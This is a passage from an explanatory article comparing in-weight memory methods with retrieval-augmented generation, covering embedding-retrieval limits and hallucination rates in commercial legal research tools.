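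Lin and colleagues taught their models 1,000 quiz facts one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested the models on Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the score by 89%, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, cut it by 71%. Sparse memory fine-tuning cut it by 11% while learning the new facts at least as well. These percentages are relative to a low starting score, which seems to have been about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the ordinary models.

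*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models and again finds little forgetting, so a provider would not have to train a new model from scratch. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model could possibly learn a user's preference from a single message. But they concede that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today, and they see more promise in skills such as coding, where it is unclear what a system should retrieve.

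### Many users, one set of weights

Even a training method that caused no forgetting would not give every user the right answer. Suppose Ana and a million other people each start a new chat and type "What is my name?" Their prompts are identical, so the model assigns the same probabilities to the possible answers for all of them. Training on everyone's correct answer moves the probability of each name towards the share of users who have it. If 2% of them are called Ana, the model gives "Ana" a probability of 2%.

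The prompt therefore has to contain something that distinguishes Ana from other users. A random user number might work fairly well, because random identifiers did little harm in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, although each fact there was only the name of a country. The provider could train the model on "User fcfb46ee is called Ana" and put the number in her prompts. But a host application that can look up Ana's number can look up her name in the same table and put that in the prompt, without training the model.

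Shared weights also have no access control. A database can check who is asking before it returns a record, but a model applies all its weights to every prompt, so anyone who typed in Ana's number could get her data. According to earlier work summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a model that has learned new facts assigns a higher probability to their answers even in unrelated contexts. If Ana had mentioned her employer, the company's name could therefore appear in a stranger's chat even if the stranger never typed her number.

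Suppose Ana asks the provider to delete everything about her. The provider can be certain of removing her data by going back to a copy of the model from before her conversation and repeating all the later training without it. This requires a new training run for each deletion or batch of deletions. Subtracting the update that her sentence caused isn't enough, because that update changed the weights from which every later update started.

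Training the model to stop giving the answer would take less computation, but it is hard to check that the fact is gone. Kaplan and colleagues point out that models often encode more knowledge than they express, and that fine-tuning may make a fact harder to retrieve without erasing it. A model that no longer gives Ana's name when asked a few test questions may still give it when asked another.

### A separate set of weights for each user

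The provider could avoid the mixing by giving each user a separate copy of the weights. One copy of a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copies for a million users would take 350 petabytes, and a server would have to load a different one for each user.

An adapter is much smaller than the model it modifies. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses W + BA instead of W. GPT-3 works with lists of 12,288 numbers, so a 12,288 by 12,288 weight matrix has about 151 million entries. If B has 6 columns and A has 6 rows, they have 147,456 entries in total, about 0.1% as many as W. At that ratio, an adapter for all of GPT-3 has 175 million parameters and takes 350 megabytes, and a million adapters take 350 terabytes. An adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters would take 14 megabytes.

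That much storage is affordable but wasteful, since a page of notes about Ana takes about 3.5 kilobytes as text, a hundred-thousandth of the size of the larger adapter. Separate adapters keep users' information apart, as long as the host application loads the right file, and the provider can delete everything about Ana by deleting her adapter. Removing a single fact is still awkward, because it is as mixed in with the other facts in the adapter as it would be in the full model.

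Tan, Zhang and colleagues say in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* that training an adapter for each user takes too much computation and is impractical for real-time updates. They instead train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It turns a user's profile into an adapter, with no training run for that user.

Other methods do the same with documents. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* presents a hypernetwork that turns new information into an adapter on demand. *SHINE* produces an adapter from a text in a single pass, and the model can then answer complex questions about the text without having it in the prompt. However, *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) calls reliably injecting large numbers of facts an open challenge.

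Hypernetworks make it easy to correct an adapter, since the provider can edit Ana's profile and generate a new adapter from it. But the provider then has to keep the profile as text, and the adapter is only a processed copy of it. The adapter's advantage is that it saves time and space in the prompt, as Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, a survey of memory held in weights. A system can reuse an adapter across many questions without processing the text again. This could save a lot of processing for a long document that many people ask about, but hardly any for one line with Ana's name in it. Huang and colleagues find that most deployed systems still supply such information as text, which people can inspect and easily revise.

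### Models that change their weights in use

Designs such as Titans use test-time training, which means that they update some of their weights while processing input. Each update reduces an error measure, as in ordinary training. The updates allow the model to carry information forward from text that is no longer in its context. Zhoubian and colleagues list the main risks as drift, instability and a mismatch between the error that the updates reduce and what the user needs. The system loses Ana's name if it resets these weights after each conversation, but keeping them requires a separate copy for each user, which brings back the storage problem.

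*Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (September 2026) proposes generating weights from live data. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could test changes. The software blocked every form of training, so each change had to come from code the model wrote.

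In eight sessions of the main experiment, the model submitted an edit three times and withdrew five times. The best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, on 490 problems that no session had used. A second edit raised it by 4 points. Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 9-billion-parameter version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

This improvement is lasting and adds no computation to each answer, but it has little to do with storing facts. The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers reached the limit of 16,384 tokens before they were finished. Before the edit, the model had often found the right result and then repeated itself until it reached the limit. A uniform change like this can fix a habit that affects thousands of answers, but it holds no information about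 any particular person.

Precise changes appear to be harder. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested leading models on 42 tasks in reading and editing weights. The models could read small networks and write working control programs directly as weights, but they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. To store names like Ana's, a model would need to make a precise change of this kind for each user without disturbing what it had stored for the others.

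## The 2020 retrieval-augmented generation system

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps facts in an external store instead of changing the model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The paper's RAG system scored higher than GPT-3 on Natural Questions, even though the model that writes its answers has 400 million parameters.

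### Finding the passages

Lewis and colleagues took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into 100-word passages, producing 21 million. A neural network called the document encoder turned each passage into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. It had been trained to produce similar embeddings for texts with similar meanings. The researchers prepared the passages and embeddings once, before anyone asked a question. At four bytes per number, the embeddings take up about 65 gigabytes.

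When a question x arrives, a second network, the query encoder, turns it into another list of 768 numbers. The score of a passage z is the inner product of the two lists:

s(z, x) = d(z) · q(x)

Here d(z) is the passage's embedding and q(x) is the question's. If embeddings had only two numbers, then for a question at (1, 2), a passage at (3, 1) would score 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, and a passage at (−1, 1) would score 1.

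Scoring all 21 million passages would take about 16 billion multiplications per question. The system avoids this with a graph that links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. The search starts at one embedding and keeps moving to neighbours with higher scores, so it scores only a small fraction of the passages. The search is approximate, so it occasionally misses the best passage.

The search returns the k passages with the highest scores (5 or 10 during training). An exponential formula then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

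p(z|x) = exp(s(z, x)) / Σ exp(s(z′, x))

The sum runs over the k retrieved passages. Suppose there are three, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### One answer from several passages

The generator is BART, a language model from Facebook. It reads the question together with one passage at a time, so three passages require three runs. Each run gives a probability for any possible answer y. The version called RAG-Sequence takes the weighted average of these probabilities:

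p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · Π p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the passages and the product over the tokens yᵢ of the answer. The product is the probability of the whole answer given one passage. If the three passages in the example give the right answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, then the total is

0.665 · 0.9 + 0.245 · 0.2 + 0.090 · 0.05 ≈ 0.65

The top passage supplies most of that. If the search had missed it and returned only the other two, their weights would have been 0.73 and 0.27, and the right answer would have had a probability of about 0.16.

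A second version, RAG-Token, averages over the passages separately for each token, so it can draw on different passages for different parts of an answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens and two passages have equal weights. One passage gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the whole answer a probability of 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, Lewis and colleagues saw it rely on one passage for the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another for *The Sun Also Rises*.

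To train the system, Lewis and colleagues used only questions and answers, with no labels for the right passages. Training raises p(y|x) for the correct answer, and the formula determines what this does to each passage's score:

change in s(z, x) ∝ (passage's share of the total) − p(z|x)

In the example, the top passage contributes 92% of the total but has a weight of 67%, so training raises its score. The second contributes 7.5% but has a weight of 24%, so training lowers its score. The query encoder learns in this way to give higher scores to passages that helped the generator. Lewis and colleagues left the document encoder unchanged because any change to it would have made the 21 million stored embeddings out of date.

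Both encoders came from Dense Passage Retriever, an earlier system trained on questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When Lewis and colleagues froze the retriever and trained only the generator, the score on the Natural Questions development set was 41.2% instead of 44.0%, so most of the retriever's skill came from its earlier training.

### Keyword search and answers from the weights

Lewis and colleagues also replaced the embedding search with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula from the 1990s. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The score fell from 44.0% to 31.8% on Natural Questions and from 53.4% to 33.8% on CuratedTrec, a smaller set of questions. Embeddings had an advantage on Natural Questions because the encoders had been trained on that dataset and BM25 isn't trained at all, but that can't explain the gap on CuratedTrec.

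BM25 scored slightly higher on FEVER (75.1% to 74.5%), which tests how well a system checks claims against Wikipedia. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because the claims centre on the names of people and things, which keyword search handles well.

The retriever often failed to find a passage containing the correct answer. When this happened on Natural Questions, RAG still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly, while a system that can only copy answers out of passages would score zero. Some passages may have held clues, and BART's weights also supplied facts. For example, BART completed Hemingway's title "The Sun Also Rises" when given only the words "The Sun" and no passage. Using facts from the weights improves accuracy but makes answers harder to trace, because a correct answer may not have come from the passages shown with it.

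### Replacing the index

Lewis and colleagues showed the clearest advantage over training by building a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 positions whose holder had changed between the dates of the two copies, and asked the system who held each one, as in "Who is the President of Peru?" They used the same model weights in every run.

| Index | Correct for leaders in 2016 | Correct for leaders in 2018 |
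|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the index changed most of the answers without a single weight update. Unlike fine-tuning, it needed no paraphrases of each fact.

The test is small and easy, with one form of question and facts that Wikipedia states often. Even so, the system got about 30% wrong with the right index. The 12% is probably higher than the 4% because articles from 2018 can still mention former presidents, but the results of later elections can't appear in articles from 2016.

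### How present systems differ

Companies that build RAG systems now rarely train the retriever and the generator together. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi, 2026) describes modular systems in which a developer can replace the retriever or the generator without changing the rest. The host application runs the search, puts the best passages into one prompt and sends it to a general model such as Claude or Gemini. The model reads all the passages at once, and its attention layers, rather than the weights p(z|x), determine how much each passage affects the answer. Developers can easily switch to a better model, but the search no longer improves through training on the answers.

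Developers now call the passages chunks, and they often split documents at headings or paragraphs instead of every 100 words, or let neighbouring chunks overlap. A small chunk gives a precise embedding but may leave out a sentence needed to understand the chunk. If chunks are large, one embedding has to represent several topics, and fewer chunks fit in the prompt.

Many systems run a keyword search alongside the embedding search because each finds text the other misses. Wampler and colleagues note that embedding search loses accuracy when a query calls for an exact match. For example, the error codes E-4471 and E-4417 may have nearly the same embedding, but BM25, a keyword search method, treats them as different words. BM25 can't, however, match "spectacles" to "glasses".

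The two searches produce scores on different scales, so a common way to merge them uses only the ranks:

merged score(z) = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

A chunk ranked fifth on both lists scores 2/65 ≈ 0.031, while one ranked first on one list and fortieth on the other scores 1/61 + 1/100 ≈ 0.026. The formula therefore favours chunks that rank fairly high on both lists.

The next step is reranking. The embedding search is fast because it encodes documents in advance, before there is a question to compare them with. A reranker processes the question and a chunk together, so it can compare them word by word. It has to run again for every pair, which would take far too long for 21 million chunks. Systems therefore usually fetch perhaps 100 candidates with the fast search and use the reranker to select the best ten. The reranker can't recover a chunk that the first search missed.

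Each chunk can also have metadata, such as its date, the product it describes and the groups of people who may read it. Suppose Ana's employer has a chatbot that searches company files. When she asks about last year's bonus, the host application can restrict the search to files from that year that she has permission to open.

If the software searches first and filters by permission afterwards, nine of the ten best chunks might come from files Ana isn't allowed to read, which leaves one for the prompt. Filtering first avoids this but can slow a graph search, because many links lead to excluded chunks. In either case, the software has to check permissions before the model reads the text, since anything in the prompt can end up in the answer.

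### Retrieval as part of pretraining

Some researchers build retrieval into the model from the start. REALM, a Google system from 2020, trains its retriever during pretraining. Unlike RAG, it also updates the document encoder, so it has to rebuild its index periodically. RETRO, a DeepMind design from 2021, fetches similar text for every 64 tokens and feeds that text into extra attention layers.

Limited Memory Language Models go further and are designed to keep facts out of the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) uses a small annotator model, trained on examples from GPT-4o, to find facts about people, places and things in the pretraining text and move them into a database. The language model trains on the annotated text and looks these facts up when needed. It was more factually precise than standard models and did as well on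 tests of language understanding. A follow-up, *Co-LMLM* (2026), drops the fixed database format and teaches the model when and how to retrieve while it learns to predict text.

In principle, this would also make facts easy to delete. But a developer who uses a finished model through an API can't change its pretraining, so ordinary RAG is the practical choice for most developers.

### Why the right chunk may not turn up

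The index may contain the answer in a chunk that makes little sense by itself. Suppose the travel policy of Ana's company has a section called "Hotels in Switzerland", and a chunk from its second page reads "The limit is 220 euros a night." If Ana asks what she may spend on a hotel in Zurich, the chunk gets a low score because it doesn't mention Switzerland or hotels. It is worse if the search returns the chunk for a question about Spain, because the prompt then contains a precise figure for the wrong country. Developers can reduce both errors by putting the document's title and the section heading in front of each chunk before computing its embedding.

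An index can also be out of date. In the test on world leaders, the system that scored 4% was using an index that was two years old. When somebody edits a document, the host application has to split it into chunks again, compute new embeddings and delete the old chunks. If the old chunks remain, the search may return both versions, and the old one may score higher because embeddings contain little information about which text is current. Permissions stored with the chunks also have to be kept up to date. Changing to a better embedding model means processing every document again, since embeddings from two different encoders aren't comparable.

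Other misses come from the encoder. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that widely used retrievers have blind spots for particular entities and that a small additional model can predict which ones. It also cites evidence that, as an index grows, embedding search returns more false matches and deteriorates faster than keyword search.

### A mathematical limit on embeddings

Part of the problem may be that a short list of numbers can't represent everything a user might ask for. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, imagine an index of n documents in which any combination of k documents could be the right result for some query. All embeddings have length 1, and each combination must have a query embedding that scores its k documents at least 2γ above all the others. They ask how many numbers, d, each embedding needs.

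Their proof is geometric. Two queries that call for different combinations must lie at least 2γ apart, or one of them would fail to produce the required gap. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the number of combinations, C(n, k), is at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives

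d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, an embedding needs at least 12 numbers for k = 2, 52 for k = 10, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000. The limit is therefore an obstacle for requests like "find every contract with this clause" if users might ask for any set of a thousand documents. For a question that two or three passages can answer, typical embeddings are much larger than the formula requires.

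Real encoders need more numbers per embedding than the minimum. Weller and colleagues skipped the encoder and adjusted the embeddings directly to fit every pair of documents, which no real system could do. With 18 numbers per embedding, this worked for at most 99 documents. They fitted a curve to results for embeddings of up to 45 numbers and estimate from it that 4,096 numbers would be enough for 250 million documents, which is a long extrapolation.

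### The LIMIT test

To test real encoders, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has exactly two correct documents. These all come from a group of 46 documents, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A small version of the test contains only those 46 documents.

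The scores are recall, the percentage of correct documents that appear among the first 2 or 100 results. The first four systems give each document a single embedding.

| System | Full test, first 2 | Full test, first 100 | Small test, first 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
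| GTE-ModernColBERT (many embeddings per document) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

These are very poor results for questions that a child could answer by reading the lists. Keyword search does well because the queries repeat the exact words of the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the small test with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89% and Qwen3's by 39%, which put BM25 behind most of the embedding models.

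The mathematical limit does not by itself explain the models' scores on LIMIT. For 46 documents and k = 2, the formula requires only 3 numbers per embedding, and the directly adjusted embeddings needed 12, while the models in the table use up to 4,096. Weller and colleagues found that scores rose with the length of the embeddings and took LIMIT as a demonstration of the limit, an interpretation repeated in surveys such as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026). They acknowledge, however, that other weaknesses must contribute.

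### Later replies

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, show that five numbers per document would be enough for LIMIT if any gap in the scores will do, however small. Number the documents and give document j the list (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). For a query whose answers are documents 3 and 7, use the coefficients of the polynomial

−(t − 2.5)(t − 3.5)(t − 6.5)(t − 7.5)

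The inner product of the two lists is the value of this polynomial at t = j. It is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number, so the two right documents score highest. The same method works for any number k of right documents, using lists of 2k + 1 numbers, no matter how many documents there are in total. The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper used a bound that ignored the gap, and they replaced it in the revised version because it depends only on k.

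Such a solution is too fragile to use. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, analyse a construction of the same size, and for 46 documents their formula guarantees a margin of only about a hundred-millionth, which ordinary rounding errors would erase. Their main result is that the largest possible margin requires only a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(n/k). For k = 10, going from a million documents to a billion raises the requirement by only about 60%, which helps explain how embeddings of 768 numbers can work for 21 million passages. They also found that a different training objective needs far fewer dimensions than the one Weller and colleagues used, which is another reason to distrust the extrapolation to 250 million documents.

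If the embeddings are long enough, something else must cause the failures on LIMIT. The results suggest that one cause is the number of irrelevant documents. Promptriever finds 54.3% of the correct documents when the index holds only the 46 relevant ones, but 3.0% when 49,954 irrelevant ones are added. Similarity scores are noisy, so with enough irrelevant documents, some will score higher than the right one by chance. S and colleagues call this drowning, and they saw a milder form of it on real data, where adding a million web passages to an index of scientific abstracts cut recall in the first ten results by about 20%.

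Another possible cause is that encoders rarely see long lists of unrelated likes in training, but the evidence conflicts. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar sentences about other things that people like, and its recall in the first ten results reached only 2.8%. S and colleagues trained a different model on part of LIMIT itself, and recall on the remaining queries rose from about 1% to 40%. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because the same 46 documents answer both the training queries and the remaining ones. A model that had only learned to rank those 46 first, in random order, would reach 22%. But training on a related dataset whose queries name two likes raised recall to 57%, so some of the improvement seems real.

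But on MS MARCO, a standard test of web search, the model's recall in the first 100 results fell from 63% to 38% after training on LIMIT and to 23% after training on the related dataset.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, attribute the problem to the query encoder. They kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated an embedding for each query that ranked the correct documents as high as possible. On LIMIT, this gave perfect recall. A trained query encoder learned all the training queries but found 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries, compared with 4.3% for picking two of the 46 documents at random. Across 20 datasets, the calculated embeddings nearly always reached 95% or more, while trained encoders rarely passed 50%.

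The gap is partly an artefact of the method. The calculation uses the right answers to find each query embedding, so there may be no encoder that can match it. Some encoders also had very little training data, since 12 of the 20 datasets had between 53 and 135 training queries each. However, Wikum and colleagues prove that the difficulty can be fundamental by constructing a task that a small network could solve perfectly but that a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn.

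Models like GTE-ModernColBERT avoid much of the trouble by keeping one embedding per token. For each token of the query they take the best match in the document and add up these matches:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The word "quokkas" in the query can then match "quokkas" in the document directly, whatever else the document lists. In Wikum and colleagues' experiment, the trained model found 99.8% of the correct documents for new LIMIT queries. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for some tasks a single embedding would have to be exponentially large, while a set of embeddings of moderate size is enough. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

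The disadvantage is that storage grows with the number of tokens and scoring takes more computation, as *NeoMME* (2026) notes. A 100-word passage has about 133 tokens, so at 128 numbers per token it needs about 17,000 numbers, 22 times as many as in the 2020 system. Compression can reduce the storage needed.

A reranker can also solve the small version of LIMIT. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it got every answer right. On the full test, however, Promptriever's first 100 results would give a reranker only 19% of the correct documents. Adding BM25's first 100 would raise that to at least 94%. According to VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search*, Weller and colleagues advise developers to combine the two kinds of search.

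## Legal research tools: wrong answers with the documents at hand

A better search gives a model better passages, but the model still has to read them correctly. Legal research is a good test of both steps, because a lawyer can check each statement in an answer against the case or statute it cites. In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale did this for three commercial tools and found that between a sixth and a third of the answers were false or cited a source that didn't support them.

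### Three products and 202 questions

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation. The Lexis and Westlaw tools search large databases of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only about 90,000 guides and articles written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

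Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depend on place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the test, so they couldn't pick them to suit the results.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. This definition of hallucination covers much more than invented cases. They point out that under a narrower definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate.

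| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to a summary on the legal research site LLRX, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools did better, but partly because they left more questions unanswered. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 45% for Practical Law. The comparison is also a little unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

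Grading the answers required legal judgement. A fourth grader re-marked 48 of them without seeing the original grades and agreed with those grades 85% of the time. This agreement is high enough to trust the large gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, but not differences of a few points.

### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters complained in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for that. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

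Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of questions its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues answer that they wanted to find out whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising implied. They say they were not estimating the error rate for an average customer, since only the vendors know what customers ask.

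Their results also weaken Dahn's objection. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which are probably the least like a lawyer's normal work. One of these questions asks for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. Dahn's post doesn't include the questions or the grades behind the 90%, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

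LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the test. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results don't cover the new version. The company also defended its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" by saying that users can follow each link to the source. But a link to a real case doesn't help if the case decided the opposite of what the answer claims. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which included a real authority cited for something it does not support.

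### One wrong answer, step by step

One question was "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" The US Supreme Court set this standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992. The standard let states regulate abortion before a fetus is viable, as long as they did not place a substantial obstacle in the way of a woman seeking one. The Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, so the correct answer is that the standard no longer applies under the federal Constitution.

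Ask Practical Law AI answered that the standard applies when a court assesses state regulations on abortion before viability. It cited three Practical Law articles, all of which discuss the reversal of *Casey*. One has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

The search had therefore found relevant and current documents, and the mistake happened later. The product lists the documents it retrieved but does not show which parts of them went into the prompt. The software may have selected a chunk that explained the old standard and left out the sentence about its end. Or the model may have received that sentence and still given the old standard, which it had learned in training from thirty years of legal writing. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model can follow a rule common in its training data instead of the retrieved text, but they could not tell which happened here.

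Lexis+ AI gave the same outdated rule in an earlier trial. It relied on a description of *Casey* in a real case that no court had overturned, so checking whether the cited case was still good law would have found no problem.

### Where the answers go wrong

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved and judged what had contributed to the error. An error can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

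| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant document found | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Document from the wrong court, place or date | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Document misread, or faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| False premise accepted | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A search for the nearest embeddings returns something even if the collection contains nothing relevant. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real order by a different judge. The order is only about 900 words long, uses the word "judge" nine times and has a plaintiff named William Luther, which probably made its embedding similar to the question's.

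A document can match the question closely and still be the wrong authority. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source supports a legal claim only for a particular jurisdiction, date, court and stage of a case. Text similarity measures none of these. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented a California rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

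Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made the error harder to spot. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and suppressed those to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, it removed the citation that a reader could have checked but kept the false statement.

Westlaw's main weakness was misreading documents. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, the court mentioned in its opinion that the defendant, Linden, had "announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection". The tool presented this as the court's own position. In at least four other answers, it stated the opposite of what a court had decided.

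The tools rarely accepted a false premise, but Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes one that did. Justice Ginsburg had joined the majority in the decision legalising same-sex marriage, but when asked why she had dissented, the tool answered that her reasons involved international copyright.

These figures also show how much a better search could help. If the tools had always found relevant documents and nothing else had changed, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would have fallen from 17% to about 9% at best, but Westlaw's only from 33% to about 26%.

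### Legal tools in 2025 and 2026

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it seems to describe older versions of the products. Newer tests cover other systems.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which could search the web, and with lawyers who did not use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers to 200 questions without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products scored 78 to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score that also covered sources and style, the AI products got 74 to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. The lawyers scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers that left out required points. The legal products' advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, for which they scored 6 points higher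 on average.

These results probably make the tools look slightly better than they are. Each question came with a hint about which jurisdiction to search, which removed a common cause of error. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing. Even with the hints, scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

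In a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX summarises, 127 law students worked on legal tasks. Those who used Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while those who used o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, produced more. Both tools made the students much more productive.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight legal research systems, pairing each of two retrievers with each of four models. The 317 questions covered the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a civil code in French. An answer counted as hallucinated if any of its claims lacked support in the evidence. The hallucination rate was between 8% and 36% with GPT-5, the newest of the four models, and reached 48% with a small Llama model.

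The choice of retriever made a large difference. GPT-5 hallucinated in 20% of its GDPR answers with BM25 keyword search and in 36% with embedding search. But another model, Mixtral, did far better with embeddings on the civil code, so neither retriever is safer in general. On a separate set of 142 questions written by hand, false premises led to high hallucination rates, unlike in the 2024 study.

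A low error rate per claim can still spoil many answers. In GPT-5's GDPR answers with keyword search, only 1.5% of claims lacked support, but an average answer contained 17.9 claims. If errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)^17.9 ≈ 24%

The measured share was 20%. Answer length may also help explain Westlaw's poor result in 2024, since its answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219.

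### Where the passage stands in the prompt

Commercial tools hide what the model receives, so researchers supply the passages themselves to study the reading step. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models questions with 20 passages each, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it was last. It scored 56.1% without any passages, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth.

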